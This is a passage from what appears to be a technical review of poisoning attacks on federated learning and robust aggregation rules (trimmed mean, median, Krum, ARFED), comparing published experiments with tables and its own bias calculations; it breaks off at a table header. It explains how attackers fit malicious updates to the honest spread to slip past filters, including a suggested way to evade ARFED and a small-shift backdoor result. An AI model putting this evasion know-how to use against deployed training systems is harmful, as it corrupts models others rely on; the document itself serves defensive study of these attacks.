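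Unequal data can also produce the same error that a label flipper aims for. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, describe label flipping as a "minor perturbation" that is hard to identify. In their non-IID experiment with 20 clients, the model recognised only about 60% of 5s before any attack and often misclassified them as 8s. They then chose to have their attackers relabel 5s as 8s. Seeing 5s misclassified as 8s therefore does not by itself show that anyone flipped labels.

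Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, measured how much harder unequal data make it to tell label-flipped updates from honest ones. They trained an MNIST network with 50 clients, ten of which changed every label y to y + 1, with 9 becoming 0. The server compared each update's direction and length with those of the other updates and tested its effect on 1,000 held-out images. On moderately unequal data, it rejected 95.8% of the flipped updates and kept 90.3% of the honest ones. On very unequal data, these figures fell to 88.6% and 76.9%. Shrestha and Joshi did not report separate results for direction, length and the held-out images, so these rates may depend largely on the held-out images.

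Rejecting more flippers also did not produce the most accurate model. On the very unequal data, accuracy was 95.3% with this screening, but 96.4% when the server kept every update and gave less weight to those from clients it trusted less.

### Visible updates that do little harm

Tolpegin and colleagues found that when one of 50 clients flipped labels, its updates formed a separate cluster but did almost no damage under plain averaging. They measured damage as the loss in recall, the share of source-class images that the model classifies correctly. Relabelling dogs as cats caused no loss, and three swaps on Fashion-MNIST had effects ranging from a 0.6% loss to a 1% gain. When 40% of clients flipped labels, the loss for dogs was 69%. An update can be easy to recognise and still have little effect because many honest updates outweigh it.

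The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work by Bhagoji and colleagues, which found that averaging can dilute wrong labels until they have little effect. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) gives a more extreme example from federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an existing model. Three malicious clients held 64.3% of the training images of circles and relabelled circles as donuts. After 50 rounds of plain averaging, the model mistook only 12.6% of circles for donuts.

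An attack's harm and visibility can also grow at different rates. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) studies networks that generate images of a requested class. It proves that mixing a share β of source images into the target class brings the learned target class closer to the source in proportion to β. The χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far the mixture has moved from the true target class, grows with β². Cutting β from 20% to 10% therefore halves the effect but reduces the divergence to a quarter.

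The damage also depends on when the flippers attack. When Tolpegin and colleagues limited them to the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as accurate as one trained without them. When flippers could attack only after round 75, recall depended heavily on the last round. If at least one of the five clients in that round was a flipper, recall on the source class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if all five were honest. The calculation for a single image suggests that the model recovers quickly because, once it has learned the wrong answer, honest clients send long gradients for the two affected rows, while flippers send short ones.

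## Experiments that set the same filters against all three attacks

A fair test of the moderate-size hypothesis has to run all three attacks against the same filters on the same data, because the hypothesis compares them. Isik-Polat and colleagues ran such a test in the experiments that led them to propose the hypothesis. The details of their results suggest that an update's direction matters more than its size for the partial-knowledge attack, but they don't establish the cause for label flipping.

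### The design

Isik-Polat and colleagues trained four networks: the small MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues, a convolutional network on MNIST, another on Fashion-MNIST and a deeper one on CIFAR-10. Training ran for 200 rounds, or 500 on CIFAR-10. All 100 clients took part in every round, each making ten passes through its data. The data were IID or non-IID, 10% or 20% of the clients were malicious, and the attackers were organized or independent. Combining these options with three attacks and four networks gives 96 attacked settings.

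In every setting, the ARFED paper compared the plain mean, the median, the trimmed mean and its own filter, ARFED, which drops any client whose distance from the global model is an outlier in any layer. It left out Krum and Bulyan because Fang and colleagues had found the trimmed mean and the median more robust. The trimmed mean had an advantage because it was given the share of malicious clients, which a real server would not know.

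Attacks often make accuracy swing from one round to the next, so the results give the lowest and highest test accuracy over the last ten rounds. These ranges do not show how much accuracy would vary across repeated runs of the experiment.

### Results on the small MNIST network

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the small MNIST network with 20 organized attackers.

| Data | Rule | No attack | Random noise | Label flipping | Partial knowledge |
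| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-IID | Plain mean | 96.4–96.6 | 14.9–26.6 | 83.8–88.3 | 13.2–16.9 |
| Non-IID | Trimmed mean | same as plain mean | 95.4–95.6 | 79.9–87.7 | 32.0–38.0 |
| Non-IID | Median | 80.7–85.3 | 90.3–92.7 | 67.7–75.0 | 21.1–35.2 |
| Non-IID | ARFED | 96.2–96.4 | 95.9–96.1 | 95.6–96.1 | 95.9–96.2 |
| IID | Plain mean | 97.7 | 31.9–43.9 | 72.4–97.3 | 11.2–12.6 |
| IID | Trimmed mean | same as plain mean | 97.4–97.5 | 96.9–97.0 | 88.3–94.7 |
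| IID | Median | 97.6 | 97.3–97.4 | 97.2–97.3 | 94.1–94.4 |
| IID | ARFED | 97.6 | 97.5–97.6 | 97.4–97.5 | 97.5 |

On non-IID data, the trimmed mean undid almost all the damage from noise. Under label flipping it was no better than a plain mean, and under the partial-knowledge attack it recovered only about 20 of the 80 accuracy points that the plain mean had lost. Under all three attacks, ARFED stayed within a point of its attack-free accuracy.

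On IID data, label flipping did little harm to any of the three filters. All three also prevented the large swings seen with the plain mean, whose accuracy varied by 25 points within ten rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean and the median lost less than two points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both fell to about 73%, from 79% and 77% without an attack. However, the published figures for these two rules are identical to the decimal in all four label-flipping settings on IID CIFAR-10, so one row may be a copy of the other.

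The trimmed mean's failure against label flipping was also worse on this network than on the other three. The next table covers all four networks, again with non-IID data and 20 organized attackers.

| Network | Plain mean, no attack | Plain mean, flipped | Trimmed mean, flipped | ARFED, flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small | 96.4–96.6 | 83.8–88.3 | 79.9–87.7 | 95.6–96.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.8 | 83.4–91.6 | 97.3–97.6 | 98.5–98.6 |
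| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8–87.4 | 73.7–79.2 | 82.7–83.4 | 84.2–87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5–77.6 | 70.8–70.9 | 72.6–72.7 | 76.8–76.9 |

Trimming helped on the other three networks, and it removed most of the damage on the convolutional MNIST network. The two MNIST rows use the same images and the same kind of split, so the network affects how well trimming works.

### Attacks of the same size in different directions

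In the partial-knowledge attack, organized and independent attackers send values equally far from the mean but choose the side differently. Organized attackers compare their joint average with the global model and all take the side opposite to the direction of training. An independent attacker compares only its own trained value with the global model, so when the attackers' trained values imply different directions, their malicious values fall on both sides of the mean.

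This makes it possible to compare different directions at a fixed size. The table gives the trimmed mean's accuracy on the small MNIST network, with non-IID data and 20% malicious clients.

| Attack | Independent attackers | Organized attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 94.8–95.0 | 95.4–95.6 |
| Label flipping | 80.9–89.7 | 79.9–87.7 |
| Partial knowledge | 91.0–91.8 | 32.0–38.0 |

The trimmed mean lost more than 50 additional points to the partial-knowledge attack when the attackers agreed on a side, although the malicious values were no more moderate than before.

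Attackers do much more damage when they agree on a direction, as a calculation made for this report illustrates. Suppose clients' values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and honest training raises a parameter by 0.2σ on average. If 20 attackers act independently, about 58% see their own value rise and send a low one, while the other 42% send a high one. That split of roughly 12 to 8 biases the trimmed mean by only 0.08σ. If the attackers average their 20 values first, they find the right direction for about 81% of such parameters. They then all send values on the same side, which biases the trimmed mean by 0.42σ, about twice the distance that honest training would have moved the parameter.

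Organized noise causes the same bias in a single round, but accuracy was still 95% because the noise falls on a random side of each parameter.

The moderate-size hypothesis holds only if many of the partial-knowledge values survive trimming. If honest values are roughly normal, almost none do. Non-IID data may have longer tails, but by Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of the values in any distribution lie three or more standard deviations from the mean on one side. That is at most 8 of the 80 honest clients, so at least 12 of the 20 values trimmed from that end are malicious, provided that the attackers have estimated the mean and spread correctly.

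Coordination among the attackers made little difference to label flipping. Independent attackers choose different wrong labels for the same digit, but they all train the network to score the correct label lower, so they still push that label's row of the output layer in a shared direction.

The attack by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi allows a similar comparison for label flipping. They designed it against a plain average, but their chosen labels also did more harm than random flips under the trimmed mean and the median. Those labels barely changed the gradients' length, so the extra harm more likely came from the gradients' direction.

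### Calculated bias and measured accuracy

The single-parameter biases calculated earlier can also be compared with these experiments. Isik-Polat and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is an inference from their results. It uses CIFAR-10 with IID data and organized partial-knowledge attackers, who send values about 3.5σ from the mean. ARFED's bias is taken as zero, assuming it rejects every attacker.

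| Rule | Malicious share | Calculated bias | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARFED | 10% | 0 | 78.2–78.3 |
| ARFED | 20% | 0 | 76.9–77.0 |
| Median | 10% | 0.14σ | 72.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 10% | 0.21σ | 71.2–71.3 |
| Median | 20% | 0.32σ | 65.7–65.8 |
| Plain mean | 10% | 0.35σ | 68.3–68.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 0.42σ | 62.4–62.5 |
| Plain mean | 20% | 0.70σ | 50.4–50.5 |

Accuracy falls as the calculated bias rises, except that the median at 20% scores 2.6 points lower than the plain mean at 10%, despite a slightly smaller bias. Most of that difference arises because the median loses about two points on this dataset even without an attack.

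The results on the other networks match the calculation less closely. In five of the eight IID settings with this attack (four networks, each with two malicious shares), the order from worst to best was the plain mean, the trimmed mean, the median and ARFED, as predicted. In two others, the ranges for the trimmed mean and the median overlap. In the last, the convolutional MNIST network with 10% attackers, the plain mean beat the trimmed mean by half a point.

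On non-IID data, the ranking of the median and the trimmed mean reverses. With 20% attackers on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean reached 46.7% accuracy and the median 38.6%. The calculation assumes that honest values are distributed symmetrically, and that assumption fails when a minority of clients hold the examples that matter for a parameter.

### Honest values lost to the filter

On non-IID data, the median lost accuracy even when every client was honest. It scored 80.7–85.3% on the small MNIST network, compared with 96.4–96.6% for the plain mean, and 64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78%. Since there were no malicious values to filter out, the whole loss comes from ignoring honest clients.

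Comparing these runs with those under label flipping roughly separates the loss caused by the median itself from the loss caused by the attack. On the small MNIST network, the median under label flipping ended about 25 points below the plain mean under no attack, and 13 or 14 of those points were lost even when no labels were flipped. The share lost without an attack was also more than half on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on Fashion-MNIST, but only about a quarter on the convolutional MNIST network. These shares assume that the two kinds of loss add up.

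On the small MNIST network, the median unexpectedly did better with 20 clients sending noise (90.3–92.7% or 89.3–90.9%, depending on whether they were organized) than with no attackers. Differences between runs, such as which clients held which digits, may be a simpler explanation than any effect of the noise. Organized noise could raise accuracy because it moves the median away from the middle of the honest values, to one side or the other at random, and so occasionally lets a minority's values through. But accuracy also rose with independent noise, which hardly moves the median.

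The trimmed mean has no such control, because with no attackers it trims nothing and becomes a plain average. The noise experiments are an imperfect substitute. Against organized noise, the trimmed mean still reached 95%, so losing a quarter of the honest values on a random side does little harm. Under label flipping, it may lose twice as many honest values, because all 40 trimmed values are honest if the flippers' values lie in the middle. The server then also loses the same unusual clients' values from both ends in every round. The published results therefore cannot show how much of the trimmed mean's drop in accuracy under label flipping comes from malicious values it kept.

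Dropping many honest clients need not reduce accuracy, however. Isik-Polat and colleagues also varied how strict ARFED was when testing it against the partial-knowledge attack, apparently on the same small MNIST network. In the strictest version, the server kept only clients whose distances lay between the first and third quartiles in every layer. That removes at least half the clients per round, including 30 or more honest ones when 20 are malicious. On non-IID data, the strictest version's accuracy was 96.2–97.3%, compared with 96.8–96.9% for the normal version. Its accuracy fluctuated more but was no lower on average.

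The median did much worse because it favours the majority's value for each parameter. ARFED averages the full updates of the clients it keeps, so a digit that a fifth of them hold has about a fifth of the influence.

### How ARFED recognises label flipping

Isik-Polat and colleagues showed that distance could expose label flippers by plotting how far two randomly chosen MNIST clients, one honest and one flipping labels, moved each layer in every round. The honest client's distances almost always stayed within the interquartile cut-offs, while the label flipper's were almost always outliers.

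This fits the earlier calculation for a single image, in which the gradient for the flipped label is much longer than the gradient for the true label once the network recognises the digit. Ten passes through the data also give a label-flipping attacker time to move its model a long way.

The plot does not rule out the moderate-size hypothesis for the trimmed mean, though, because a layer can be an outlier even when none of its individual values is. Suppose honest clients' parameters move randomly and independently around the global model, and a label flipper's move 1.2 times as far. Any single value from the flipper would look ordinary, but across the 2,010 parameters of the output layer, the flipper's distance from the global model would be nearly 13 standard deviations above the honest average. Label-flipped updates may therefore be extreme when measured by layer, even if their values are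 moderate when each parameter is sorted separately.

The plot covers only one client of each kind. On CIFAR-10, ARFED rejected about as many clients as there were attackers under both label flipping and noise. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the rejected clients were the malicious ones.

ARFED can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST with only honest clients, it scored 82.4–84.3%, three or four points below the plain mean. With 10% independent noise attackers on the same data, it scored 80.8–83.8%, compared with 84.2–86.0% for the trimmed mean.

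A more serious limit is that Isik-Polat and colleagues tested their own method and included no attack designed to defeat it. The partial-knowledge attack was designed against rules that treat each parameter separately, and it does not limit its distance from the global model. In the example with an honest movement of 0.2σ, its layers move more than three times as far as honest ones. Attackers who knew about ARFED could instead shift their values by about 1.1σ, so that their layers moved an ordinary distance. ARFED would then keep all 20 attackers, and their combined effect of 0.22σ on each parameter would cancel the honest movement wherever they had guessed its direction correctly.

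The cut-offs also depend on at least three quarters of clients being honest. If more than 25% of clients send distant updates, the upper quartile is itself a malicious client's distance, which moves the cut-off outwards. The experiments test at most 20% malicious clients, and Isik-Polat and colleagues do not establish how many attackers ARFED can handle.

### Other tests on similar data

Since *ARFED* (2021), other studies have run several attacks against the trimmed mean, the median and Krum. The closest match is *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), which uses 100 clients for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 20% of them malicious. It also uses HAR, movement data from the phones of 30 people, and Purchase, shopping records divided among 40 clients. Each client's image data are less skewed than in *ARFED*, with about half the examples from one class and the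 rest from the other nine.

The noise has a variance of 200, and the label flippers reverse the order of the labels, so 0 becomes 9. In the Trim attack, also due to Fang and colleagues, the attackers design updates to push the trimmed mean or the median as far as possible from its value without the attack. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Data | Plain mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, noise | Trimmed mean, label flipping | Trimmed mean, Trim attack |
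| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 | 21 | 26 | 29 | 47 |
| HAR | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 26 |
| Purchase | 17 | 21 | 21 | 28 | 47 |

Label flipping did more damage to the trimmed mean than noise did on only two of the four datasets, while the Trim attack did far more damage on all four. Under the Trim attack, the median's error was 23% on MNIST, 35% on Fashion-MNIST and 16% on HAR, all lower than the trimmed mean's, and 48% on Purchase, about the same as the trimmed mean's. These results agree with the median's smaller calculated bias.

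These results also include the control that *ARFED* lacks. The trimmed mean differs from the plain mean even without an attack, so the server evidently still trimmed. Trimming alone raised the error by 4 points on Purchase, and label flipping added another 7. On Fashion-MNIST, trimming added 3 points and label flipping another 8. Discarding honest values therefore accounts for roughly a third of the damage on these datasets, compared with about two thirds on the most unequal split that Peng and colleagues tested.

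Under the same noise, the plain mean had an error of 90% on MNIST but only 21% on Fashion-MNIST, where it did better than the trimmed mean. Such a large difference between two similar image tasks is hard to explain by the attack alone, which is a reason for caution about this result.

### Krum and reversed updates

Krum also failed against label flipping in a test on text. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) compared several versions of Krum with the plain mean on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. Under injected noise, all the Krum versions were more accurate than the plain mean, on both IID and non-IID data. When malicious clients swapped the two labels, the Krum versions struggled and the plain mean also failed. The paper's explanation is that Krum filters out distant outliers, while label-flipped updates lie close to honest ones.

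With only two classes, swapping the label exactly reverses the output-layer gradient when the network gives each label a probability of one half, as in the earlier calculation. Krum could detect this reversal only if honest clients' updates differed from each other by less than the reversal moved the update.

In a sign-flipping attack, the attacker trains normally and then reverses the update by multiplying it by a negative number. Results for this attack vary widely. *SpectralKrum* (2025) calls it "high-magnitude but geometrically simple" and reports that the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and several other rules reached high accuracy against two attackers. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), many standard filters lost a lot of accuracy to sign flipping when 40% of the clients were malicious.

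The difference in malicious share may explain much of this. The median's maximum bias is 0.32σ when 20% of the values are malicious, and the same formula gives 0.97σ at 40%. The size of the negative multiplier also matters, because a large one makes the update easier to recognise.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* also contradicts the usual finding that filters handle noise better than label flipping. All the robust rules it tested did about equally well against both.

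### A benchmark of 15 attacks

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and did not propose a defence of its own. The data were either IID or moderately non-IID, and clients sent either a single gradient or the result of several local training steps, which gave four conditions for each dataset.

Averaged over the defences, random noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, more than any other attack, while label flipping lowered it only to 70.1%. On MNIST, noise was among the less harmful model-poisoning attacks. Average accuracy there was 66.5% under noise and 57.6% under an attack that makes small shifts based on the spread of honest updates.

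These averages do not show that noise defeats outlier filters, because an average looks the same whether every defence half succeeds or half of them stop the attack completely and the rest fail. Zhang and colleagues say that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median can deal with simple noise. Their label flipping attack was targeted, changing labels to one chosen class, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its success. On MNIST, it achieved the intended error in 26.6% of cases.

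In all eight of the benchmark's conditions, the median was more accurate than the trimmed mean when averaged over the eight model-poisoning attacks. On MNIST, the median's overall average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 59.1% for the trimmed mean and 62.4% for the plain mean. The median's smaller bias seems to have helped more than ignoring honest values hurt, probably because the benchmark's non-IID splits were milder than the two-class split in *ARFED*.

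On non-IID MNIST with single gradients, the plain mean averaged 94.7% accuracy across the seven data-poisoning attacks, most of which aim to cause particular errors. The median averaged only 74.9% and Krum 75.7%, though both stayed close to 95% on IID data under otherwise identical conditions. The plain mean included every malicious update and still did well, so most of the 20-point gap must come from the filters ignoring honest values.

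### Unequal data and larger attacks

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) used 200 clients with moderately or very unequal data and raised the malicious share from 10% to 40%. Several filters remained competitive when few clients attacked but deteriorated as the share grew. With 40% label flippers on CIFAR-10 and moderately unequal data, Bulyan was the best standard rule, at 62.2% accuracy, while the paper's own method reached 70.5%. Bulyan's guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be malicious, so a 40% share is well beyond what it was designed for.

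The experiments also included reversed gradients and a small-shift attack, but not random noise. The results can therefore show how filters perform with unequal data and many attackers, but not whether extreme updates are easier to remove than moderate ones.

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Das and Sen, 2026) compares its own defence with the plain mean, FoolsGold and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The paper excludes Krum because it was too unstable under untargeted poisoning, and does not test the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median. The new defence kept 97.8% accuracy on MNIST even when 90% of the clients changed every label to the next digit. It relies on a small set of correctly labelled examples on the server, which the outlier filters lack.

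## Experiments with updates fitted to the honest spread, and whether deployed systems face them

An attacker can try to get past a filter by sending updates no further from the honest average than honest updates are. The earlier calculations suggest that filters would keep such updates, and that even a small shift does lasting damage if it recurs every round. Experiments since 2019 support both points for several filters. But most of these experiments give the attacker about a fifth of the clients, and critics doubt that anyone could control so many in a real system.

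### What a few clients reveal about the rest

To fit an update to the honest spread, an attacker needs to know the honest mean and standard deviation σ of each parameter. When data are IID, malicious clients can estimate both from their own data. If they first train honestly, their updates come from the same distribution as everyone else's, so they serve as a random sample. With twelve malicious clients, the typical error is about 0.29σ for the mean and about 0.2σ for the standard deviation. Neither error depends on the number of honest clients, so adding more of them doesn't make the estimates less accurate.

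The sample is less reliable when clients hold different classes. Suppose 20 of 100 clients hold 7s, and honest training changes some parameter by 1 on those clients and by 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. If five of the clients are chosen at random to be malicious, almost a third of the time none of them will hold 7s, and they will wrongly conclude that all honest clients agree on 0. Even the correct mean and standard deviation can mislead, because a value of 0.6 is only one standard deviation above the mean, yet no honest client sends it. If the malicious clients all come from one region and hold similar data, adding more of them does not correct the error.

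When clients' data are moderately unequal, an attacker can still usefully estimate the direction of honest updates. Fang and colleagues measured how often malicious clients could tell from their own training whether honest training would raise or lower a parameter. In an MNIST network, the malicious clients were right for 72% of the parameters when they made up 10 of 50 clients, and for 76% when they made up 20 of 100, compared with 50% for guessing.

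Unequal data also help the attacker by widening the honest spread. As Fang and colleagues made the MNIST split more unequal, error rates rose under every attack except their attack on Krum, where they fluctuated. Error rates also rose with no attack, so the attacks caused only part of the increase.

### Small shifts that always go the same way

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) challenged the assumption that an attacker must make large changes and see everyone's data. They studied distributed learning on IID data with 51 clients. The malicious clients used their own results to estimate the honest mean and standard deviation, and all sent the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. This shift raised every parameter in every round, regardless of which way honest training would have moved it.

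The first experiment measured how much bias a model can tolerate. Every client applied the shift, and the server used a plain average, so the whole shift reached the model. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Data | No shift | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

A repeated bias of half a standard deviation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half. This supports the earlier argument that a bias of a fraction of σ matters, although the CIFAR-10 network was weak even without the attack. Baruch and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls more on CIFAR-10 because the task is harder, so clients' updates vary more and σ is larger.

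Baruch and colleagues report how far accuracy fell under each rule in their main CIFAR-10 test, where 20% of clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by 1σ. These falls must be percentages of the 59.6% baseline, since accuracy could not drop by 66 percentage points from there. The biases in the table were calculated for this report and assume normally distributed values. The trimmed mean here is a variant that averages the values nearest the median, and the figure for Bulyan assumes that its first stage keeps every malicious update.

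| Rule | Reported fall | Implied accuracy | Calculated bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% | 0.20σ |
| Trimmed mean (variant) | 45% | 33% | 0.51σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 0.86σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 1.00σ |

The paper's summary rounds this to a 50% loss of accuracy with 20% malicious clients. The higher the calculated bias, the lower the accuracy. Krum's 20% accuracy is close to the 20.9% the network reached when every client shifted its update by 1σ, which suggests that Krum selected a malicious update in almost every round.

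Plain averaging did best because honest clients diluted the shift, whereas the filters gave the malicious values more weight by discarding honest ones. The ranking was the same on MNIST, with 24% malicious clients and a shift of 1.5σ. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend plain averaging, since a single client sending huge values could ruin the average.

Here the filters failed because the malicious values were moderate in size. All three rules kept values that they would have removed if they had been farther from the mean. But size alone cannot explain the damage, because honest updates lie just as far from the mean and largely cancel each other out.

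Much smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With 24% malicious clients and shifts of at most 0.2σ, the trimmed mean produced a CIFAR-10 model that misclassified 80.7% of images marked with a bright square, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. The malicious clients chose these shifts by training on marked images, so the shifts were far more targeted than a uniform rise in every parameter.

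### Full and partial knowledge

Fang and colleagues designed their attacks to push each parameter in the opposite direction from honest training. Their main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and repeated each setting 50 times. The table shows error rates, the share of test images that the model got wrong. Besides MNIST, it includes CH-MNIST, a collection of 5,000 microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer.

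| Data | Rule | No attack | Random values | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | Median | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
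| CH-MNIST | Median | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Fang and colleagues generated the random malicious values in this table by fitting a normal distribution to the clients' honest values for each parameter and drawing from it. The malicious values were therefore about as moderate as the honest ones. They did almost no harm on MNIST, and on CH-MNIST they did much less than the directed attacks. An update of moderate size may pass a filter, but it also needs a consistent direction to do much damage.

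Another of their comparisons supports this. They tried one attack that moved the result as far as possible in any direction, and a second that moved it as far as possible against the direction of honest training. Both worked well against Krum, but the second did substantially more damage against the trimmed mean and the median.

Against a trimmed mean, by contrast, an attacker gains nothing by moving values further past the most extreme honest value. Fang and colleagues show that an attacker with full knowledge does the most damage with any values beyond that extreme on the chosen side, and they kept theirs close to it only to make them harder to detect. The trimmed mean should also remove most of the values sent in the partial-knowledge attack, but its error on MNIST still more than doubles.

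Full knowledge helped the attackers little against Krum but considerably against the trimmed mean on MNIST. With logistic regression, the trimmed mean's error was 0.12 without an attack, 0.23 with partial knowledge and 0.52 with full knowledge. One likely reason is that attackers with partial knowledge misjudge which way many parameters are moving and so speed up honest training of those parameters.

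Updates fitted to one filter often failed against another. In the logistic regression tests, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 0.14 because its updates, measured as whole vectors, were too far from the others. The attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 0.14 to 0.70 but raised the trimmed mean's error only from 0.12 to 0.15.

### Why label flipping looked weak

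Fang and colleagues concluded that label flipping had limited success against robust rules, whereas Isik-Polat and colleagues found that it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by about ten points or more on non-IID MNIST. The disagreement is partly a matter of emphasis, because label flipping looks weak beside an attack that raises Krum's error to 0.75, but it still more than doubled the trimmed mean's error on CH-MNIST.

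Part of that error on CH-MNIST came from the filter. Without an attack, plain averaging had an error of 0.09 and the trimmed mean 0.17, so trimming honest values added 0.08. Label flipping added a further 0.20. The filter therefore caused just under a third of the total increase, close to its share on Purchase and Fashion-MNIST in the later tests with similar splits.

On MNIST, the data split probably explains part of the disagreement. Fang and colleagues sent half of each digit's images to one group of ten clients and spread the rest over the other groups. Most clients therefore had examples of every digit, and nearly all the honest ones could offset an attacker's wrong labels with correct ones. Isik-Polat and colleagues gave each client only two digits, which left far fewer honest clients to offset a given mistake.

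Clients in Fang and colleagues' experiments also trained less locally, taking one gradient step on 32 images before reporting back, while clients in Isik-Polat and colleagues' experiments made ten passes over their data, which gave label-flipping clients far more time to fit their wrong labels.

Results also depend on when researchers measure the damage. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the median's error under label flipping was 0.16 at the end of training. When they instead kept the best model from any round, the error was 0.06, the same as with no attack. Isik-Polat and colleagues report ranges over the last ten rounds, which show such swings.

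Fang and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels affects the error rate, which would help explain why CH-MNIST fared worse. But each CH-MNIST client also had only 40 training images, compared with 600 on MNIST, and trained a different network. Having fewer images makes honest updates vary more, which increases the bias that remains after filtering. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

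Fang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate form of data poisoning, which took ten days of computing to produce 240 harmful training examples. In ordinary centralised training, these examples raised the error from 0.10 to 0.16. When they were spread over 20 malicious clients, the error rose to 0.15 under plain averaging but by only 0.01 under the trimmed mean or the median. This was a mild test, because each malicious client received about 12 bad examples and presumably still held its 60 good ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about clients whose labels are all wrong.

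### Staying within honest distances

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed attacks that limit how far malicious updates are from honest ones. In their Min-Max attack, a malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update is no more than the greatest distance between two honest updates, as Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) explain in *XFED*. In their Min-Sum attack, the sum of a malicious update's squared distances from all the honest updates is no more than the largest such sum for any honest update.

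When honest values are independent and normally distributed, the Min-Max limit allows a shift of about 1σ on every parameter. It allows more when clients' data differ. If the updates from two unusual honest clients are each a distance u from the honest average, in unrelated directions, a malicious update in a third direction can also be about u from the average. The most unusual honest clients therefore set the attackers' limit, and a server that tightens its filter to exclude the attackers will exclude those clients first.

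Mouri and colleagues also tested attackers who never communicate with each other. Each malicious client sees only its own data and the global models from the server. It reverses the direction of its honest training and estimates a plausible size for its update from how far the global model has recently moved. The table compares this attack with older ones on IID data, with 20% malicious clients. It gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training rounds.

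| Data | Rule | Baruch and colleagues' attack | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues' attack | No communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Plain mean | 5.0 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| MNIST | Median | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain mean | 38.9 | 22.1 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 18.8 | 20.5 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
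| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 38.6 | 16.0 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 21.9 |

Baruch and colleagues found that plain averaging resists their attack best. This held on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the median and Multi-Krum lost much less accuracy than averaging did. The filters also helped greatly against the attacks in the last two columns, except for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10.

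The attackers don't need to communicate because honest training gives them a common direction. On IID data, honest updates point roughly the same way, so if clients each reverse their own update, the reversed updates also point roughly the same way. Isik-Polat and colleagues' independent attackers did far less damage than organized ones, but they shifted every parameter by a similar number of standard deviations, even where their own training only weakly indicated the common direction. Mouri and colleagues' attackers make the largest shifts to the parameters that their honest training changes most, where their directions are most likely to match.

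A second version of the attack pushes equally hard on every parameter and sets the update's length by the same rule. The trimmed mean lost 15.2 points to it on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.2 to the first version, and the plain mean lost 29.4 points on MNIST, compared with 81.4. In these two comparisons, direction therefore made a large difference between updates of similar length. The lengths may not have stayed equal, because the attackers set them from the movements of a model that their attack was already changing. The median on MNIST showed no such difference, losing 13.7 points to the second version and 12.2 to the first.

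Mouri and colleagues also varied the size of the malicious updates without changing how the attackers chose their direction. *ARFED* did not test the moderate-size hypothesis directly, and this experiment comes closest to doing so. The next table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, including results for FLAME, a defence that drops updates too far from the global model.

| Rule | Smallest updates | Standard size | Largest updates |
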